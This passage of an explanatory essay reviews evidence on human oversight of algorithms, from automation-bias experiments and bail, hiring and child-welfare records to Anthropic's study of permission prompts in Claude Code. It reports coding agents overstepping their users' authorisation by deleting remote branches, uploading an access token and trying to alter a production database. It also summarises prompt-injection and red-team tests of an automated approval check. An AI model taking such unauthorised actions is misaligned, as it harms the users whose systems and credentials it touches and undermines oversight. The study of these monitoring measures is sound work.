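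The algorithm's recommendation became the final prediction for one group, while the other group could change it. Being able to make changes increased the share of choices in favour of the algorithm from 66 to 73 percent, but it also increased the average error of the final predictions from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants who could make changes were nonetheless more confident in their predictions.

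The participants changed 63 percent of the recommendations, so they weren't rubber-stamping them. But they changed 60 percent of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 points, and 64 percent of the rest. When they changed one of the worst, they moved it by 9.6 points on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. They therefore failed as what Sele and Chugunova call an "emergency brake".

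The participants could intervene and could earn a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy, but they had no information beyond what the model used. Nothing in that information distinguished the students who did unexpectedly well, so participants could not tell which recommendations were badly wrong. They also never learned how accurate their earlier predictions had been. The experiment is therefore a fairly good guide to oversight by an official who sees only the data that the software has already used. It is a poor guide to oversight by a physician who has further information, such as that her patient refuses transfusions.

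The loss of accuracy was also small, and could be outweighed if more people used the algorithm. Suppose that people who reject the algorithm use a worse method, and that the right to make changes affects only those who accept it. Based on the experiment's figures, allowing changes would improve overall accuracy if the worse method were off by more than about 24 points. A firm whose staff would otherwise ignore good software might reasonably let them adjust it.

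### Comparing the combination with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.2 is a gap of about 2 points.

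People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The comparison with people alone can mislead someone deciding whether to keep a human reviewer. It shows that the AI helps the person, but the person may still be making the AI's decisions worse.

Which of the two was better alone made a large difference:

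| Condition | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| Human better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

One study in the analysis illustrates this pattern with two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People identified birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy on their own and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was 4 points lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

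This resembles Bainbridge's point about judging a superior machine, and it counts against the safety view. Adding a person reduced accuracy where software outperformed people, which is where organisations have the strongest reason to automate. But these are averages, and results varied greatly between experiments. The analysis also excludes tasks that people or AI could do only with the other's help, and it covers only the performance measures researchers chose.

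A 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all from different studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, the combination again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). More capable AI had not removed this problem, at least in the published experiments.

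AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data for this update. The researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors could have affected the results. The similarity to the earlier analysis is reassuring, but the same three researchers designed both, so an independent check would be more reassuring. More than 90 percent of the results lacked a measurement of the AI working alone, so they can't show whether the person improved on it.

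### Discriminatory recommendations

Some people want a human reviewer to prevent unfair decisions, even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether reviewers do this.

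The researchers had 528 people do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models to predict these results from personal characteristics. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models didn't. Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each pair to hire or lend to, with a generic model, a fair model or no model. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done, or how much that applicant had repaid.

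The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without a model, they favoured women and Germans. The generic model favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair model, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

Inattention may not be the only reason participants failed to correct the generic model. The researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality affected each applicant's grade. But the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' validation, at about 91 percent against 85 percent, so ignoring them could cost money. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

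Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when a model rated one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. The results show that people can reject a lot of good advice from a model and still adopt its discriminatory bias. In terms of the review formula, a reviewer with a high false block rate doesn't necessarily have a high catch rate.

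The professionals' own prejudices had about as much influence when they used either model as when they used none. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment does not show whether reviewers would do better with clear instructions about when to overrule the model, which participants asked for.

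### Remedies that researchers have tried

The evidence is mixed on the most obvious remedy, explaining the machine's reasoning. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations might work mainly by persuading people to accept the AI's answer, so this finding doesn't establish that they help people improve on the AI. The Joint Research Centre's experiment can't isolate the effect of explanations because everyone who used a model received them.

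Experience with an algorithm may do little to help people supervise it. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers say that participants in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. The article also gives examples of successful oversight by people who took over from autonomous cars in danger, child welfare experts in the UK who corrected bad algorithmic advice, and chatbot users who spotted factual errors. These people could often draw on something besides the machine's output, such as a view of the road or their own knowledge of the subject.

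Skitka tested several workplace remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, a second learned that they had to, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

Teaching students about the errors was the only measure that significantly reduced how often they followed wrong instructions. It helped, but these students still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 percent), compared with 3.84 for students who had heard only that they could check. Nothing reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. Adding a second person didn't reduce either kind of error, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and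 a colleague with no other work might do better.

Paying people for accuracy wasn't enough in Zurich or in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Neither had an unpaid comparison group, so reviewers might have done even worse without the money. Making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in an experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. If so, an employer can't get the same result by telling reviewers they are responsible.

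Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in a series of crimes and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own view. Incorrect support distorted their judgements, particularly when they received it first.

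Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer is one of the more promising remedies, because it gives them something to compare with that answer. It also removes most of the labour saving, since the reviewer has to do the whole task. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Judging first therefore suits a few serious decisions better than a long queue of routine ones.

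Reviewers could instead concentrate on the cases where they are most likely to help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The study didn't measure whether these strategies caught more errors.

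Dividing the work between person and machine has some further support. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain was not statistically significant. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results, including when compared with whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers warn that this association may reflect other features of those experiments. If it holds up, people may be most useful doing the parts of the job they do better than the machine, rather than reviewing everything it produces.

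### Rare errors and real stakes

In most of these experiments, mistakes cost participants a few euros or francs, or nothing at all. People may take more care when a patient's health or their own job is at risk. But they may also have less time, more interruptions and a manager who dislikes delays, so it isn't clear that they would catch more errors.

The machines also failed far more often than many deployed systems do. A student in Skitka's simulator faced 12 failures in about 67 minutes. With a system that fails once in a thousand events, the same student would have to fly for about 133 hours to face that many. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively after a long period without trouble, so short experiments could overestimate how often people catch failures in very reliable systems. But a gross error, such as a loan for a thousand times the amount requested, should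 be easier to spot than a mistaken forecast of someone's maths score.

Researchers could save time by planting extra errors, but that changes the behaviour they want to measure. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. An employer measuring how many errors its reviewers catch has the same difficulty. Planting few errors will give an imprecise estimate, while planting many will probably make the reviewers more suspicious than usual.

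## Approval prompts in coding agents

Researchers can plant an error in a coding agent's approval requests without making the reviewer suspicious, because users already answer many such requests. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran such an experiment with 1,053 people. It published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) as part of its case for making an automated check, rather than the user, the default reviewer.

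### What a permission prompt costs

A permission prompt shows the user the agent's proposed command, such as one that deletes a folder, and pauses the agent until the user approves or refuses it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but not for reading files in the project. The user is therefore a human in the loop for most actions that could do damage.

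Agents sometimes propose damaging actions. Anthropic logs such cases internally, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a few. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than its user intended.

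Asking the user to approve every action is time-consuming because agents take many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, and so roughly 40 actions. If half of those needed approval and each answer took ten seconds, the user would spend a little over three minutes answering prompts.

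An agent can wait much longer for an approval than a person takes to give it. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. If such an agent asked for permission at 11 p.m. and the engineer came back at 8 a.m., one prompt would delay the work by nine hours. Runs of that length were still unusual in early 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

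Frequent prompts also lead to what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue," in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Many users had already found ways to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often have run with no check at all.

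### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed.

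The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and would have allowed only 6 that they had refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
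| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person as a second reviewer behind the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent (943 commands). If testers' mistakes were independent of the check's, they would be expected to catch about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so these commands were probably harder for people to catch as well.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline. However, people who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless chance alone decided when a dangerous command appeared, part of the decline could reflect which testers received it late.

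Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command at the start. A likelier reason is that prompts interrupt people who are trying to finish something else. That may be partly why the testers caught a smaller share than the student judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment, whose only job was judging programs.

### Why a rejection rate is not a catch rate

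People approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The remaining 3 percent therefore can't be used to estimate what share of dangerous commands people catch.

A catch rate counts only harmful commands, while a rejection rate counts all of them. If a share p of commands is harmful, and h and f are the catch rate and false block rate from the review formula, the rejection rate is

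**ph + (1−p)f**

Suppose a user sees approval prompts for 1,000 commands, 10 of which are harmful. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless commands that they would rather handle differently. A careless user refuses 30 harmless commands and approves every harmful one. Both users reject 3 percent of the commands, but their catch rates, the share of harmful commands they refuse, are 100 percent and zero.

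A 3 percent rejection rate would be worrying by itself only if harmful commands were common. If 10 percent of commands were harmful, for example, users would catch at most 30 percent of them. The experiment does not depend on how common harmful commands are, because every tester saw a command that the researchers knew to be dangerous.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, the outlines the agent presents before it starts work. They reject commands much less often, possibly because they may read plans more closely. But people often reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous, so the 39 percent figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

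The difference also fits how people divide the work with the agent. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. A plan mostly concerns what to do, whereas a permission prompt usually concerns how to do it, which the user has already handed over to the agent.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and included only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two ten-point scales, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database.

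Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate for auto mode was 2.4 percent, and it was lower than the manual approval rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which can differ greatly from shares of all sessions. If people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones, the same percentages would give 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automated ones, so auto mode would have the worse record. These totals are hypothetical, but without the real ones nobody can tell which mode causes more harm per session. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) describes manual approval as more than twice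 as likely to "result in" harmful actions, a claim the sample cannot support.

Users also chose their own modes. Anthropic's documentation suggests manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so manual sessions may have given the agent more opportunities to damage something important. But auto mode attracts long tasks, which give an agent more time to do harm. Manual mode also applies users' broadest rules for skipping prompts, while auto mode does not, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that never produced a prompt.

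The comparison is also uncertain because it relies on a model to grade whether the user requested an action or the agent chose it, and even people can disagree about what a vague instruction covers.

### How far the results carry

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. It reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, users of the feature complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). That figure could also reflect which developers choose auto mode. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the design of its experiment, but not to dismiss the result.

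Testers probably caught fewer destructive commands than developers would in their own projects, because they had nothing at stake and were unlikely to know what normal activity looked like in an unfamiliar environment. But they may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Chance matters much less, since with 1,053 testers it would typically shift the result by at most about two percentage points in either direction.

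However, developers would have to be about six and a half times as good as the testers to match the check, so the check probably beats the average user at stopping clearly dangerous commands. The 13.6 percent figure is a much weaker guide to how a database engineer would respond to a command that threatened her own database.

Many dangerous actions are less obvious. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. The check missed 17 percent of them and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch such actions in their own work. Anthropic does not report what share of these actions people caught, or how often the 1,053 testers wrongly blocked safe actions.

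Outside firms have also tested auto mode, but their results provide little evidence about human reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on simulated attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after improvements. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. Ji and others have independently stress-tested auto mode, but a stress test can't measure the miss rate in ordinary work.

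In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people who click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. He points out that the check would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would reduce the damage from a bad command instead of relying on a person or an automated check to catch it.

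The 11 percent could also apply to a larger number of commands, because an agent that rarely stops for approval does more work and may propose more dangerous actions. In the experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the check would have let through 116. An agent under the check would have to propose almost eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. This margin is large, but it would be smaller for subtle actions if the check misses more of them or people catch more.

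Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. This advice is compatible with the experiment if careful review means a few unhurried decisions by someone who knows the system. A developer who merely switches manual mode back on for an afternoon of database work will face another long series of prompts and may soon answer them as the testers did.

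### From approving to interrupting

When auto mode launched in March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval of each file write and shell command by default, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. In an October 22 update, the company said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

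The change moves most users from in the loop to on the loop. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer alternative or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it returns to manual approval. Users therefore see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them concern actions the check flagged as risky, so people may read them more carefully, although the experiment didn't test this.

Experienced users were already turning off manual approval more often than new users while it was still the default. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, during about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5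 percent for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. But interruptions are no better than rejections as a measure of caught errors. In about a third of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that even these users interrupt fewer than 10 percent of turns.

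Interrupting also works only if the harm takes time. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong module, but not a deletion that finishes in under a second. On Anthropic's public API, through which customers build their own agents, a model classified only 0.8 percent of actions as irreversible. If that estimate is right, a product that required approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt the user about once in every 125 actions. That might be rare enough for people to read what they approve, if software can reliably identify irreversible actions in advance.

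Interviews suggest that developers do less live monitoring than Anthropic's interpretation implies. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched agents work, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning. When they noticed an agent going wrong, some found it easier to restart it than to correct it.

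Developers discussed reviewing the result more than any other kind of oversight, but it was slow. They found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and they had to review it again after each fix because the agent might have changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Others checked test results instead of the code, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Developers tended to trust the agent when they knew little about a programming language or library, even though they were then least able to notice a mistake.

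Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made live monitoring less important. People supervising an agent for several hours might behave differently. Default settings would still matter a great deal, since some developers had never changed them.

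The developers put much effort into plans, which fits the high rejection rate Anthropic found. Many then treated an approved plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. The plan is a reliable guide only if the agent follows it, and the agents in Anthropic's incident log did damage, or tried to, by taking steps their users had not intended.

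## Workplace records of people overriding algorithms

Anthropic could measure how often its testers caught a dangerous command because the company had chosen the command. Courts, employers and hospitals hold much larger records of people overruling software, with real consequences, but those records don't show which decisions were correct, and the override itself often prevents anyone from finding out.

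### The missing outcome

If a judge detains a defendant whom software recommended releasing before trial, the court never learns whether release would have been safe, because the defendant has no chance to skip a court date or commit a new crime outside. Similarly, a firm has no work record for an applicant it rejected, and a child welfare agency that decides not to visit a family doesn't learn what a visit would have found.

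In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants whom the software would release, the judge releases 80, and 8 of them skip court or get arrested again, a rate of 10 percent. The software's rate depends on what the other 20 would have done if released. If none of them would have caused trouble, the software's rate would have been 8 percent, so the judge made things worse. If all 20 would have, the rate would have been 28 percent, and the judge's overrides were excellent. We can't assume that the 20 resemble the 80, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the software couldn't see.

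The record shows which harmful actions got past the reviewer, but not how many of the blocked actions were harmful, so it lacks the data needed to calculate either the catch rate or the false block rate in the review formula.

An employer or court could observe the missing outcomes by ignoring a random share of overrides. Ignoring an override is hard to defend when it might protect a child or keep an innocent person out of jail. Researchers have instead looked for accidents of scheduling, hiring or programming that reveal some of these outcomes.

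### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Software scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the top score for new arrests. The judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

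The researchers used the judges' rota to estimate the missing outcomes. The shift largely determines which judge a defendant gets, so judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, including defendants a stricter judge would have detained, so their cases show how those defendants behave when released. For each score, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if the software had released everyone up to that score.

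Without this step, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the software would have ranged from 0 to 98 percent between the most and least favourable assumptions about detained defendants.

Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. A judge who released 90 percent of defendants was compared with a program that released the 90 percent with the lowest scores. Matching the rates kept lenient judges from looking unskilled merely because they accepted more risk.

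On this comparison, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the software. Their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges, with a standard error of 14 points, did worse than someone choosing defendants at random. The other 10 percent did better than the software.

The judges may even have detained safer people than they released. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among the defendants they released and an estimated 14.7 percent among all defendants. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that about 9 percent of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released, though a small error in the 14.7 percent estimate would change that figure a lot. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate. But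 it would increase the number of incidents, from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

The better judges didn't override the software less often than the others, and they didn't have more experience or different politics, but they were less likely to be former police officers. Both groups treated facts that the software also used, such as prior arrests, in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used facts that the software lacked.

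The weaker judges were less likely to release someone with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the better judges on mental health, drug use and money.

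These labels are rough, because the researchers counted a judge as better if there was more than a 10 percent chance that the judge outperformed the software. But the differences weren't just luck. If a judge's record in the first half of the period predicted a misconduct rate one point above the software's, the judge's rate in the second half was, on average, 0.69 points above it. A court could therefore try to give discretion only to judges who use it well, but it would need many cases per judge to identify them.

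Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because the law in this city doesn't allow judges to consider anything besides misconduct, so judges can't defend their overrides by citing other goals. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities in their release decisions, so a trade-off between accuracy and fairness is unlikely to explain the result.

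However, judges also respond to pressures other than accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, and Albright thinks they may have changed the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on the software's advice can presumably share the blame if the release goes wrong. If so, following the software more often isn't a sign that a judge trusts its predictions.

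### Hiring managers

A bail hearing in that city usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge had generally decided beforehand. Hiring managers have a better chance to learn something the software lacks, because they can interview people. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 445 managers at 15 firms that hired for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, from best to worst. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whoever they preferred.

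The researchers measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the worker stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25 percent, so the test contained useful information.

To measure how often a manager overruled the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted every pair in which a lower-rated applicant got a job and a higher-rated one didn't. They divided the total by the largest number of such pairs the manager could have produced. Suppose five applicants rated green and five rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two pairs. Hiring four yellows would have made 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the manager's exception rate is 10 percent. The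 average exception rate in the data was 22 percent.

A one standard deviation higher exception rate, meaning how often managers overruled the test, was associated with workers staying 6 to 7 percent less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better, workers should have stayed longer where exceptions were more common. The test also lengthened stays less at locations with more exceptions, by about 9 percent where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, compared with about 26 percent where it was average.

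Comparing managers instead of individual decisions avoids the problem of missing outcomes for rejected applicants. Hoffman and colleagues also recovered some of those outcomes, because firms sometimes hired a rejected applicant a month or more later. Green applicants whom a manager had passed over stayed in the job about 4 percent longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. When a manager had hired a red applicant first, the passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the red, and the passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. These later hires were still available and still wanted the job, so they may differ from the applicants who were never hired.

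A more serious gap is that the data include hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turns a job down and the manager then hires a yellow, he appears to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers used only groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this mistake is less likely. Managers might also have chosen faster workers even if they would leave sooner, but output per hour, recorded for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign of that.

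The study is good evidence for Kahneman's view that people overrule algorithms too often. It is weaker evidence for forbidding all exceptions, since a manager who makes a few well-chosen ones could do better than one who makes none. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit exceptions, particularly for managers who make many, but warn that limits could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones. They also think managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs, where a test captures less of what matters.

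### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

The strongest field evidence for keeping a human involved in decisions comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the software malfunctioned. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how the hotline's call workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool summarised county records as a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked a case as a "mandatory" investigation if it predicted a high enough risk that a child would be placed outside the home, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

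For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family's history could be missing from its score. The researchers later recalculated the scores, which let them compare cases in which workers had seen the same score but the correct scores differed.

| Cases the workers saw | Share they chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15, too low because of the fault | Almost 60% |
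| Other cases with a score of 11–15 | About 30% |
| All cases marked mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly marked mandatory | 57% |

The difference between the first two rows shows that the workers didn't simply follow the displayed scores. They investigated about 30 more of every 100 underrated cases than they would have if they had. Where the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right. Their decisions followed the risk scores more closely after the tool was introduced than before, so they weren't ignoring it either.

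The investigations provide a partial check that doesn't depend on the software. Among the underrated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of the investigations led the agency to offer the family services, compared with 15 percent for other cases in that range. The check is only partial because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they didn't visit.

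The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate an overrated case only when its score was among the highest. They declined 43 percent of the cases wrongly marked mandatory, compared with 34 percent of all mandatory cases. In the review formula, that makes the catch rate 43 percent and the false block rate somewhat below 34 percent. This is better than chance, but a reviewer with those rates would be worth having only if wrong recommendations were fairly common or very harmful. Some of the "false blocks" may have been sensible, since workers were supposed to consider things the score left out, such as whether the agency had recently investigated the family.

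De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as the correct one. Their main result therefore shows that workers recovered part of what a working tool would have told them, but not that they outperformed such a tool. The bail judges, by contrast, were using software that functioned normally. The same people might make a good program's decisions slightly worse on most days and prevent a great deal of harm when it breaks. An organisation that measured its reviewers only while the software worked would conclude that they only made decisions worse.

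The workers had two advantages that other reviewers may lack. They still heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even where the score had been calculated from a mistaken zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired later, who had always had a score, would do as well.

Workers can correct individual cases without noticing that the system is broken. A worker who hears an alarming call can order an investigation without suspecting the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the facts it was using, which suggests that they hadn't. The workers protected some of the families whose scores were wrong, but the fault kept producing wrong scores for later families.

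### Radiologists who share the reading

Breast cancer screening offers better data because a cancer that screening misses usually becomes apparent later. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) used this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* to test whether AI could do part of the mammogram reading. They counted "interval cancers", which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

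The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. Comparable groups of women went through each system, so there was no need to infer what would have happened under the other one.

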